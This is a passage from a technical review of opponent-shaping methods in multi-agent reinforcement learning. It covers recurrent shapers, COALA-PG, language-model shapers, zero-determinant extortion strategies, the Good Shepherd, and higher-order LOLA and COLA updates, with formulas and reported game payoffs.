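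Within-episode and across-episode memory can overlap, since a long episode may on its own contain enough moves to identify the co-player's current policy. In matching pennies with 100-round episodes, Shaper did as well without across-episode memory as with it.

A recurrent shaper may also be able to track its position in a trial. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the first round of each episode looks different from the others because there are no previous moves to observe. A recurrent network can learn to count these first rounds and so work out how much of the trial remains. The M-FOS network for the matrix games had no direct way to do this.

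The co-player may have a recurrent memory too. Khan and colleagues clear it at the start of each episode, so only the co-player's parameters carry over. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the naive learners keep their memory between episodes. Two such learners with identical parameters can play differently at the start of an episode, so a sufficient state must also include the co-player's activations.

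### Co-players that learn from many games at once

A learning program usually plays a batch of games in parallel and follows the average gradient, because the gradient from a single game would be too noisy. When a shaper is the other player in all of these games, it runs as one copy per game, and the copies have the same weights but separate memories.

If the co-player learns from a batch of 16 games, each copy of the shaper sees only one sixteenth of the experience that determines the next update. Khan and colleagues give the example of a batch in which the games have different payoffs, so the co-player's update reflects payoffs whose effects a given copy never sees. A copy might see the co-player profit from defecting, then find it more cooperative in the next episode because defection failed in the other 15 games.

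To give every copy access to the whole batch, Khan and colleagues mix the memories before each update:

$$\tilde h_j = \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} h_i + (1-\lambda)\,h_j$$

where $B$ is the number of games in the batch, $h_j$ is the memory of the copy in game $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much it takes from the average. The second term preserves what is specific to that copy's own game. The original M-FOS program already averaged over the batch in this way, though Lu's group didn't analyse the step.

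In tests on the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, averaging made a significant difference in only one case, where it helped M-FOS learn the prisoner's dilemma faster. This is probably because the games in these batches all had the same payoffs and players, so each game was a fair but noisy sample of the co-player's experience. Averaging should matter more when the games differ, but it can't help when the co-player learns partly from games with other players, since the shaper has no copy in those games.

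### COALA-PG

Batches also make it harder to train the shaper. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* addresses this with a training method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). The paper first defines a batched version of the shaper's partially observable problem. The hidden state consists of the co-player's parameters and the current states of all $B$ games. Each step advances every game by one round. At the end of an episode, the co-player updates on the whole batch and all the games restart.

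Each copy of the shaper chooses its move from its own record of the trial, without any mixing of memories. This allows the trained agent to play single games too, where there is no batch. COALA-PG changes how the training program credits a move with its consequences. Write $a_l^j$ for the move in game $j$ at step $l$ of the trial, $h_l^j$ for the record of game $j$ up to that point, and $r_l^j$ for the shaper's reward. A trial has $L$ steps, and $e(l)$ is the last step of the episode that contains $l$. The gradient of the shaper's average total reward per game is

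$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \nabla \log \pi(a_l^j \mid h_l^j)\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=l}^{e(l)} r_k^j \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=e(l)+1}^{L} r_k^i\right)\right]$$

Changing the weights along the factor $\nabla\log\pi$ makes the move more likely, and the bracket is the credit the move receives. Until the episode ends, a move can affect only its own game, so the first term includes only rewards from game $j$. The co-player updates after the episode, and through that update the move can affect play in every game, so the second term includes later rewards from all of them.

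To see why the factors of $1/B$ matter, suppose a cooperative move lowers the shaper's reward in the current episode by 1. If the co-player learned from this game alone, the move would make it more cooperative and raise the shaper's later rewards by 3. In a batch of $B = 16$ games, the move has one sixteenth of that effect on the co-player's update. The shaper then gains 3/16 in each of the 16 games, or 3 in total, which is more than the 1 it loses, so the move is worth making. COALA-PG gives the move a credit of $-1/16 + 3/16 = 1/8$.

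The M-FOS update lacks the first factor of $1/B$, so it gives the same move a credit of $-1 + 3/16 = -13/16$ and trains the shaper to stop cooperating. An ordinary policy gradient that treats each game separately counts the later gain of 3/16 only in the game where the move took place. It therefore weighs the loss and gain in the same proportion, and its credit is also negative. Both errors grow with the batch size, because the immediate loss keeps its full weight while the benefit of shaping is divided by $B$.

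The paper tests these methods on a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A trial has 20 episodes of ten rounds, and the co-player learns from 16 games at a time. Agents trained with COALA-PG earned considerably more from naive learners than agents trained with either alternative. The COALA-PG agents rarely defected in the early episodes and exploited the co-player's cooperation towards the end of the trial, as a shaper that can track time within the trial should. Agents trained with the M-FOS update defected from the start. They used the same single recurrent network as the COALA-PG agents, so the difference comes from the training update, not the two-network design.

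In another version, the shaper met a naive learner three times out of four and another shaper otherwise. It was not told which it faced, so it had to infer this from play. When a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent trained together in this way met each other, they averaged 0.850 and 0.853 respectively, close to the 1 they would have earned by always cooperating.

The second test game, CleanUp-lite, requires longer sequences of actions. Two players share a small grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. A player earns 1 for each apple it picks. New apples become less likely to grow as dirt accumulates in the river, and none grow once there are three patches of dirt. The game begins with three patches, so nobody can earn anything until someone cleans. Cleaning benefits both players but takes time away from picking apples. Players can also "zap" each other, and a successful zap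 freezes the target for five steps.

In these trials of 100 episodes with 64 steps each, COALA-PG agents taught naive co-players to clean more and zap less. The COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the alternative methods. Their co-players also earned more than those agents' co-players, because a cleaner river produced more apples for both players. These comparisons use five training runs per method.

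### Memory written as text

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applies the same idea to language models. These have no recurrent memory to carry from one episode to the next, so its method, ShapeLLM, puts the memory in the prompt. In each round, the shaper reads a description of the game, the previous round's moves and a running count of each outcome in the trial so far, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The model replies with a single token, its move. The naive co-player reads only the description and the previous moves.

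The counts keep the prompt short, but they leave out the order of events. After two episodes, a record of 20 mutual cooperations and 20 mutual defections could come from a co-player that is learning to cooperate or from one that has stopped cooperating. The counts do add up to the number of rounds played, so they still give the time step.

Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and training changed only a small set of added weights. A trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, played in five parallel games. The table gives average payoffs per round after training, over five runs for each shaper.

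| Game | Two naive learners (each) | Shaper | Co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The last game changes only the shaper's payoffs, so that mutual cooperation is the shaper's best outcome. In this game and in the Stag Hunt, the shaper brought its co-player to an outcome much better for both. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the co-player could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so it ended up far from a best response. The shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against co-players that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, so its advantage didn't depend on a cooperative start.

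These payoffs are strong evidence that one language model can influence what another learns, but weaker evidence that a shaper with frozen weights can do so by reading its text memory. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated less, then held its cooperation steady while the co-player kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. But this happened during training, while the shaper's weights were changing. Khan and colleagues tested their shapers by freezing the weights and introducing new learners, whereas the language-model experiments had each pair that trained together play another 100 games. By then, the co-player in matching pennies had become so predictable that it lost over 99% of rounds, and an opponent that only anticipated its moves would have won just as often.

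The paper also tests whether extra information alone explains the results by giving one of two naive learners a summary of play. The summary wasn't enough to produce shaping, but it covered only the current episode, and the learner still updated after every episode instead of at the end of the trial. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of memory across episodes from the effect of training on the whole trial's reward.

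## What a policy blind to the co-player's learning can achieve

The shapers described so far track the co-player's learning through its parameters, a recurrent memory or a written record. A player that makes a fixed commitment uses none of these, but in the prisoner's dilemma it can still get a learner to cooperate fully while cooperating only part of the time itself.

### Extortion with a one-round memory

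Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the last round can force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the co-player does. On the payoffs used here, their extortionate strategies enforce

$$s_X + 2 = \chi\,(s_Y + 2)$$

where $s_X$ is the player's long-run average, $s_Y$ is the co-player's, and $\chi$ is the extortion factor. Mutual defection pays −2, so each side of the equation measures a gain over mutual defection. With $\chi = 3$, the player always gains three times as much as the co-player.

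Press and Dyson prove this by making a determinant equal zero, which is why they call the strategies "zero-determinant". A shorter argument gives the same result. Let $v_{CD}$ be the share of rounds in which the player cooperates and the co-player defects, let $p_{CD}$ be the player's probability of cooperating after such a round, and define the other outcomes similarly. In the long run, the share of rounds in which the player cooperates equals the share of rounds after which it cooperates, so

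$$(p_{CC}-1)\,v_{CC} + (p_{CD}-1)\,v_{CD} + p_{DC}\,v_{DC} + p_{DD}\,v_{DD} = 0$$

The player chooses all four coefficients. In the four outcomes, its own gains over −2 are 1, −1, 2 and 0, and the co-player's are 1, 2, −1 and 0. The player's gain minus three times the co-player's is therefore −2, −7, 5 and 0. If the player sets the coefficients to one tenth of these numbers, the equation becomes the extortion relation with $\chi = 3$. The resulting policy cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after cooperating alone, 0.5 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection. (For the more common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Press and Dyson's example with the same factor uses 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0.)

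The co-player's best reply is to cooperate in every round. The player then cooperates in 5/7 of rounds and averages −0.71, while the co-player averages −1.57. M-FOS also averaged −0.71 against its look-ahead best-responder, so its trained policy exploited the co-player about as much as this one does.

Once the co-player cooperates fully, a larger extortion factor $\chi$ gives the player a higher payoff. With $\chi = 10$, the player averages −0.57 and the co-player −1.86. As $\chi$ grows, these averages approach −0.5 and −2. The earlier limit for commitments against a best-responder was also −0.5, so extortion can get arbitrarily close to that limit.

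But a co-player learns to cooperate more slowly against a greedier player. Suppose a co-player that has always defected tries cooperating once. It loses 1 in that round, and if $\chi = 3$, it gains 10/7 on average from the player's later cooperation. The net gain is 3/7, compared with only 1/7 if $\chi = 10$, so a learner that follows its gradient has less reason to start cooperating with the greedier player.

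Press and Dyson simulated a learner that made small changes that raised its own payoff, playing against a fixed extortion strategy with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they plot, the extortioner reached its maximum score. They have no proof that this always happens, but if it does, the extortioner can leave the strategy in place.

People can also learn to accept extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that paired human subjects with computer players using fixed zero-determinant strategies. More than half of the extortioners ended with an average payoff above that for mutual cooperation. Extortion outperformed a more generous strategy when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer.

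But how well extortion works depends heavily on the co-player. If two extortioners meet, both relations can hold only if each player gets −2. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that these strategies are unstable in an evolving population. A co-player that understands the situation may also refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs in the hope of a better offer. Press and Dyson advise the extortioner to watch for such refusals and consider lowering $\chi$, which means giving up the fixed commitment.

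They also describe strategies that set the co-player's average payoff to any chosen value between −2 and −1. A player could switch among these strategies to reward the co-player for some property of its last 1,000 moves. This would be dynamic shaping. They recommend switching slowly, because the player can judge the co-player's behaviour only by averaging over many rounds.

### Why longer memory doesn't help against a fixed player

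Press and Dyson prove that a player with a longer memory gains no advantage over a fixed opponent with a shorter one. Let $h$ be the last round, which both players remember, and $H$ the older history that only the long-memory player remembers. If the short-memory player moves $x$ and the other moves $y$, then

$$P(x,y \mid h) = P(x \mid h)\,\sum_H P(y \mid h,H)\,P(H \mid h)$$

The sum is a one-round-memory policy that averages the long-memory player's behaviour over older histories, weighting each history by how often it comes before $h$. If the long-memory player used this policy instead, each outcome would occur as often as before, so both players' average payoffs would stay the same.

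For example, a player that alternates between cooperating for 100 rounds and defecting for 100 averages −1.5 against tit-for-tat. So does a player that repeats its own last move with probability 0.99.

The proof requires $x$ to depend only on $h$. A naive learner's policy may condition on only the last round, but its parameters $\phi$ depend on earlier rounds, so its move also depends on $H$. The two players in the example are therefore not interchangeable against a learner. In the earlier three-action game, playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 earned 0.9 per round, while committing to a fair coin flip between them earns at most 0.

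The result is also limited because the equivalent short-memory policy depends on the opponent. A player who doesn't know which fixed opponent it faces may still need a longer memory to find out.

### The Good Shepherd

Press and Dyson's strategies fix the division of the gains but take no account of how long the co-player needs to learn. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, searched for the fixed policy that earns the most over the whole learning path:

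$$\max_\theta \sum_{k=0}^{49} R(\theta,\phi_k) $$

Here $\theta$ is the player's one-round-memory policy, $R$ is its payoff, and the co-player is a naive learner with parameters $\phi_k$. M-FOS can choose a new inner policy at each step $k$, but this player must use the same $\theta$ for all 50 steps. Payoffs from early steps count too, so the search penalises a policy that takes too long to teach the co-player, even if it would eventually extort a lot.

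As in M-FOS's training, the program updates its weights $\theta$ only after each run of learning, then starts again with a new learner. One version differentiates through the whole learning path. The other uses evolution strategies, as Shaper does, so it doesn't need access to the learner's internals.

The published Good Shepherd algorithm changes the policy only between learning paths, although *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) lists the Good Shepherd among mechanisms that adjust themselves during use.

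Balaguer and colleagues tested both versions on 12 symmetric games with two players and two actions. They compared the tuned policy with always cooperating, always defecting, random play, tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and, for one version, LOLA. The tuned policy did significantly better than the best alternative in the prisoner's dilemma and only matched it in the other 11 games. The experiment shows that tuning can improve a fixed commitment, but it didn't include a shaper like M-FOS for comparison.

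A fixed policy also worked on people in a resource game. Four participants each put part of an endowment into a pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6. A small neural network then divided the proceeds, with the participants' welfare as its objective rather than a payoff of its own. Over ten rounds, it achieved higher welfare than equal, random or proportional division, both with simulated learners and in an experiment with 236 human groups. The human result is less secure because many participants dropped out. The program replaced them with random play, and the analysis excluded these responses, which made up 39% of the total.

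### Agents with more memory

Khan and colleagues compared the Good Shepherd with M-FOS and with Shaper, their recurrent agent whose memory lasts the whole trial. In the prisoner's dilemma, each trial had 100 episodes of 100 rounds, and the co-player learned by PPO. The table gives average payoffs per round over 20 co-players. The cooperation rates are approximate because they come from solving the payoff equations used earlier for M-FOS.

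| Agent | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Agent cooperates | Co-player cooperates | Agent's payoff in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | 10% | 100% | 0.9 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 | 27% | 83% | 0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 | −1.3 | 80% | 90% | 0.0 |
| Naive learner | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

The Good Shepherd raised both players' payoffs well above mutual defection. It took slightly more of the gains than its co-player, but a far smaller share than the extortion strategies above. Some of its gap to Shaper may therefore be because training didn't find the best fixed policy. Still, Shaper's −0.1 is more than any commitment could earn from a best-responder.

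The co-player's −2.8 is well below −2, so its play was far from a best response. One likely reason is its very large learning rate. A large update can make cooperation almost certain, after which the learner rarely defects and gets little evidence that defection would score higher. Shaper's score may depend on this weakness, and a learner without it might lose much less.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether an agent would respond when its co-player stopped learning. They froze the co-player's policy after two episodes, a change the agents had never encountered in training. Shaper then earned −0.8 and its co-player −2.0, while an agent without across-episode memory earned −1.25 and its co-player −1.75. Shaper adapted to the co-player's frozen policy, defecting against defectors and exploiting full cooperators.

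The payoffs imply that Shaper and the agent without across-episode memory each cooperated in about 40% of rounds, while Shaper's co-player cooperated in about 80% and the other agent's co-player in about 58%. Shaper's advantage therefore came from getting more cooperation, not from defecting more often. The test may also overstate the value of across-episode memory, because the paper's graphs show the Good Shepherd as the agent without it, and the Good Shepherd also lacks recurrent memory of the current episode.

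Khan and colleagues' memory-reset test in matching pennies separates the two kinds of memory more cleanly. It compares the usual Shaper with a version whose memory is cleared after every episode.

| Rounds per episode | Memory kept across episodes | Memory cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The paper's table labels the second agent "w/o History", but the text describes it as lacking context, meaning memory across episodes. In a two-round episode, the agent sees at most one earlier move before its last choice, which is too little to identify the co-player's policy. In a 100-round episode, it can use some rounds to find the co-player's tendency and the rest to exploit it.

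An agent that starts every episode with the same weights and an empty memory plays the same inner policy throughout the trial, so it is a fixed commitment by the earlier definition. With long episodes, this agent earned 0.5 per round. A best-responding co-player would have held it to 0 or less, but the learning co-player didn't find the best response.

The Good Shepherd's commitment earned nothing because it could use only the previous round. For instance, a rule that copies the co-player's last move exploits a co-player that favours heads, but a learner that also sees the previous round can learn to play the opposite of its own last move and win every time. So a policy that remembers enough of the current episode can exploit what its co-player has learned, even if it ignores how the co-player learns.

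### When the board preserves the past

Without any memory, the Good Shepherd did about as well as Shaper in the Coin Game. Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on two larger grid games, called "in the Matrix" games, in which players gather coins marked cooperate or defect. The mix each player has collected sets its probability of cooperating when the players interact. The table gives average payoffs per episode, with the agent's first.

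| Agent | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix | Matching pennies in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 | 0.14, −0.14 |
| M-FOS with evolution strategies | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 0.11, −0.11 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Naive learner | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 | −0.10, 0.10 |

In the Coin Game, a memoryless policy, which reads only the current board, can still punish past defections because the positions on the board often reveal what just happened. For example, both players and a coin start an episode on the same square only 0.12% of the time. If they share a square later, both players went for the same coin and its replacement appeared underneath them, so one of them took a coin of the other's colour. The policy can respond to that defection just as tit-for-tat can when the state contains the last moves.

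High scores in this game also don't prove that an agent is shaping. Khan and colleagues found that an experienced agent could collect the coins before a new co-player reached them, so the co-player got too little reward to learn from. After they centred each player's view of the board on that player, new learners could compete with experienced ones.

The grid version of the prisoner's dilemma hides more of the board, and Shaper clearly did better than the Good Shepherd there. In the first 20 episodes, Shaper picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins. This left its co-player with mostly cooperate coins, and the co-player earned rewards for using them. The Good Shepherd still earned almost three times as much as a naive learner, and its co-player earned more than Shaper's did. When the trials continued to 1,000 episodes, the Good Shepherd still earned 15.43 and its co-player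 25.43, so its success in this game didn't depend on the learner having too little time to adapt.

### Matching pennies and the no-regret ceiling

Shaper's 0.9 per round in matching pennies seems to conflict with the earlier result that no shaper can beat the value of a constant-sum game against a no-regret learner. That result applies in the long run, however. Over $T$ rounds, the shaper's total can exceed $T$ times the game's value by as much as the learner's regret. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, study how much of this margin a shaper can collect from a family of learners that includes Hedge. With a constant step size $\eta$, the regret of these learners is at most

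$$\frac{A}{\eta} + B\,\eta\,T$$

for some constants $A$ and $B$. If $\eta$ stays the same as the game gets longer, the second term allows a fixed loss per round, and the learner is not a no-regret learner. For the loss per round to vanish, $\eta$ must shrink as $T$ grows, but not so fast that the first term becomes too large.

A shaper can collect much of the second term by alternating between heads and tails, as in the earlier two-episode cycle. Against Hedge, playing heads earns 0 on average while the learner is choosing at random. Playing tails in the next round earns $\tanh(\eta)$ on average and makes the learner's scores equal again.

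| Step size | Shaper's average per round | Total over 10,000 rounds | Hedge's regret limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.381 | 3,808 | 5,001 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 498 | 507 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 50 | 119 |

The last column gives the standard regret bound for Hedge in this game, $\ln 2/\eta + \eta T/2$. The learner would have earned 0 by always playing heads or always playing tails, so its regret equals the shaper's winnings.

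A shaper that committed to a fair coin would win nothing here, because each of the learner's actions is a best response to it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that fixed play can win something in other zero-sum games where the learner starts out using actions that aren't best responses. For example, suppose the learner has a third action, forfeiting, that always gives the shaper 1. Against a fair coin, Hedge at first forfeits a third of the time, then gradually stops. With a step size of 0.01, the shaper wins about 41 in total, however long the game lasts. This gain is proportional to $1/\eta$, while the gain from alternating is proportional to $\eta T$. Limiting both requires a step size of around $1/\sqrt{T}$.

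*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) extends the comparison to noisy learners whose step sizes change over time. Under its conditions, constant play wins at most a fixed total, while alternating play wins an amount that grows at least in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. If the step size in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum over $T$ rounds grows like $2\sqrt{T}$, so the total keeps rising while the average per round falls towards zero.

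The trained shapers faced learners that updated once per episode, so the relevant horizon is the number of episodes, which was 100 for M-FOS. If each episode counts as one round, a Hedge learner with the best constant step size for that horizon could lose up to 0.12 per round. M-FOS won 0.20 and Shaper 0.9, so their co-players were less protected than a well-tuned Hedge learner. As in the earlier example, the co-players' regret was at least as large as their losses.

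Khan and colleagues list a learning rate of 1 for the co-player in the prisoner's dilemma but give no separate rate for the simple version of matching pennies. In the grid version, the co-player's learning rate was constant, and Shaper still earned 0.14 per episode when trials ran to 1,000 episodes. The co-player's regret was therefore still growing in proportion to the length of the trial, which could not continue indefinitely with a no-regret learner.

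## Two shapers: non-stationarity one level up

The augmented state treats the co-player's learning as part of a fixed environment, which works only while the co-player's learning rule $f$ stays the same. If the co-player is also a shaper, its inner policy comes from a meta-policy of its own. Write $\omega$ for the weights of that meta-policy, and $x_k$ for the pair of inner policies from the last episode. The co-player's next policy is then

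$$\phi_k \sim \nu_\omega(\,\cdot \mid x_k)$$

Within a trial, $\omega$ doesn't change, so the first shaper still faces a Markov decision process, with $\nu_\omega$ in place of $f$. But between trials the co-player's training program adjusts $\omega$, so the same choice in the same meta-state can lead to a different result. For example, suppose both players have just played something close to tit-for-tat. Early in training, the co-player might respond to a defecting shaper by slowly becoming less cooperative, so the shaper gains from a few episodes of defection. Later in training, the co-player might respond by defecting for the rest of the trial, which leaves the shaper worse off for having defected.

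The first shaper could add $\omega$ to the state. If the co-player's training program follows a fixed rule, the larger state is sufficient again, and the shaper could choose how to play each trial partly for its effect on $\omega$. But whoever trains the co-player could also choose the training rule for its effect on the first shaper. That rule would then have adjustable parameters, which the first shaper would also have to add to the state. Enlarging the state works each time only if the co-player's side follows a fixed rule at the next level up.

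The computation required rises steeply with each level. In Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, $x_k$ has ten numbers, while a meta-policy network of the size they used has roughly 4,000 weights. Each step at the new level is a whole trial at the old level, and each trial is a whole training run.

An outside observer could end the regress by recording both players' weights and both training programs. The combined system would then change according to fixed probabilities, but neither player would have anything left to choose.

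### Updates that anticipate updates

The same regress appears in LOLA, which assumes that the co-player is a naive learner. This is false when two LOLA agents meet. Second-order LOLA assumes a LOLA co-player, third-order LOLA assumes a second-order one, and so on. Let $h^i_n$ be player $i$'s update at order $n$, where order 0 is naive learning. Then

$$h^1_{n+1} = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1\big(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 + h^2_n(\theta^1,\theta^2)\big)$$

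and similarly for player 2. At every order, an agent that meets its own kind assumes a co-player one order lower than the one it faces.

Foerster and colleagues tested whether this would start an arms race in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the average payoff of the agent in each row.

| Agent | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
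| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA, but a LOLA agent loses by switching to second-order LOLA, even when its co-player is a LOLA agent, as the second-order method assumes. Foerster's group called this encouraging but not proof that LOLA is safe from exploitation, and suggested that a method with a broader search might exploit it. M-FOS later did so when trained with the genetic algorithm.

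Using ever higher orders may not help either, as *COLA* (Willi, Letcher et al., 2022) showed with the Tandem game. One player picks a number $x$ and the other picks $y$, and their payoffs are $2x-(x+y)^2$ and $2y-(x+y)^2$. Let $s=x+y$. When $s=1$, neither player can gain by changing only its own number. If both players use $\alpha=1$, the order-$n$ update is $2^{n+2}-2-2s$.

| Order | Update | Update when $s=1$ |
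|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | $2-2s$ | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | $6-2s$ | 4 |
| 2 | $14-2s$ | 12 |
| 3 | $30-2s$ | 28 |

Each agent above order 0 expects the other to subtract 2 for every 1 it adds, so raising its own number appears to lower the total. The updates grow without limit as the order rises, but the sequence converges if $\alpha$ is small enough.

Willi and colleagues' alternative is to look directly for a pair of updates that predict each other correctly. They call updates $h^1$ and $h^2$ consistent if, for all parameters,

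$$h^1 = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+h^2), \qquad h^2 = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1+h^1,\theta^2)$$

COLA (Consistent LOLA) trains two neural networks to minimize the difference between the two sides. It needs only second derivatives, whereas each higher order of LOLA needs another order of derivatives.

Consistency doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the Tandem game with $\alpha=1$, one consistent solution is for both players to use the update $1-s/2$. Each player correctly expects the other to give way by half of whatever it adds. But these updates move the players to $s=2$, where their payoffs sum to −4, compared with 0 at $s=1$. Willi and colleagues prove more generally that consistent updates can move players away from stable outcomes, an "arrogant" behaviour that earlier researchers had blamed on LOLA's inconsistency.

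Consistent solutions aren't unique either. In the same game, both players could use $-2-2s$. If the players use different solutions, both predict wrongly, so they also need to agree on one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the higher orders of LOLA are almost consistent at a look-ahead rate $\alpha$ of 0.03, but every method tested ends in mutual defection at that rate. At a rate of 1, the higher orders diverge, while COLA reaches a noisy version of tit-for-tat with a nearly optimal total payoff, although its updates are far from consistent. COLA also requires the co-player's parameters and payoff function.

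Cooijmans and colleagues point out another inconsistency in these methods, which predict the co-player's update but treat the agent's own parameters as fixed. Their method, MeVa, accounts for later updates by both players. If both players use MeVa, each one correctly assumes how both will update.

### Mutual shaping as ordinary learning

M-FOS's training is model-free, so Lu and colleagues can avoid nesting one update inside another. In what they call meta-self-play, two M-FOS agents play trials against each other, and the training program adjusts both agents' weights between trials.

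But each adjustment still treats the other agent's current meta-policy as fixed, just as a naive learner treats the other agent's current policy as fixed. The risk is also the same. If one agent's meta-policy always chooses constant defection, the other's best response is to do the same, so both can get stuck there. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such independent learning is unstable and depends heavily on where it starts.

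"Model-Free Opponent Shaping" therefore controls the starting point. During training, an M-FOS agent meets a naive learner with probability $\lambda$ and another M-FOS agent otherwise. The value of $\lambda$ starts at 1 and falls to 0 slowly enough for the agents to stay close to optimal against the current mix of opponents. The idea comes partly from a procedure in game theory that selects among equilibria by starting all players from a shared belief about how a rational player would act.

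With this schedule, two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each in the prisoner's dilemma, which means they cooperated in about 99% of rounds. Their final inner policies were close to tit-for-tat. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.09 in the same tests. In Chicken, two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 each, so they almost never collided, unlike pairs of LOLA agents.

These are good outcomes, but Lu's group reports no self-play results without the schedule, so it's unclear how much the schedule contributed. The self-play scores come only from PPO, not the genetic algorithm. The group also trained a separate agent for each pairing, so the scores don't show how agents from this schedule would do against a shaper with a different training history.

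Meta-self-play removes the regress from the calculations, but another player could still exploit the way M-FOS agents train. That player would shape the M-FOS agent's weights over many trials, just as M-FOS shapes a naive learner over many episodes. Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Agents that learn within an episode

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* explains why mutual shaping can lead to cooperation. Training against naive learners rewards extortion. When two extortioners meet, each can gain by cooperating more, just as a constant defector gains by starting to cooperate with an extortioner. In a mixed population, agents meet both naive learners and one another, so they learn first to extort and then to cooperate.

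Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether the same process would occur without separate learners and shapers. Their agents are small recurrent networks that play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each payoff is 2 higher than the one used here, so mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. An agent's weights stay fixed during the episode, but its memory lets it respond to everything that has happened so far.

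Weis and colleagues train each agent against another learning agent in half of its episodes and against static "tabular" players in the other half. The tabular players remember one round, and each has five randomly chosen cooperation probabilities. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it faces. Unlike Lu's group, Weis and colleagues keep the mixture the same throughout training.

They tried two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method that treats the co-player as part of the environment. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains the network to predict the whole course of play, including the agent's own actions. To choose an action $a$ after history $h$, the agent simulates 15 rounds ahead with this network and estimates the action's value $\hat Q$. It then acts with probability

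$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat Q(h,a)\big)$$

where $p$ is the network's prediction of its own action. Because $\beta$ is only 0.01, a 10-point advantage raises the odds of an action by just 11%, so large changes in behaviour build up over repeated training. The network starts by learning from 200,000 games between random tabular players. In each of 30 phases, the agent then plays 20,000 more games, and the program retrains the network from scratch on all the games so far.

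Both methods led to cooperation between learning agents, with ten random seeds. Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection instead:

- **Identifying the co-player.** The agent received a tabular player's five probabilities at the start, or a signal that it was facing another learner.
- **Removing the tabular players.** The learning agents trained only against each other.

Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on agents having to work out whom they are playing. Telling agents whom they are playing probably prevents cooperation because they can then learn one policy for tabular players and another for learners. The second result is harder to interpret for PPI because that test also used random actions in place of the initial games between tabular players.

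These tests don't rule out a simpler explanation. Some tabular players reward reciprocity, so an agent unsure of its co-player's identity might learn to reciprocate with them and then do the same with other learners. Weis and colleagues therefore tested their explanation in stages.

An agent trained only against tabular players learned to identify a particular player's strategy and move to a best response within the episode. A new agent, trained against the first with the first one frozen, learned to extort it, cooperating just enough to keep it cooperating. When two agents trained to extort in this way were then trained against each other, both became more cooperative, within episodes and over the course of training.

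The results for A2C are less stable. In the final stage, its agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 per round, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI extortioner. The PPI extortioner took the larger share but earned less than the 1 that mutual cooperation would have earned it. Weis and colleagues suggest that the PPI agent's target may have been harder to exploit, or that A2C found a better way to exploit its own target.

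The paper describes the cooperation from mixed training as "robust", but the evidence covers one game, one episode length and one mixture of co-players. The A2C results also come from training settings tuned separately for each experiment. The paper suggests that the approach could scale to foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind current AI agents. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiments used small networks and don't test it.

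### Learner and shaper in one network

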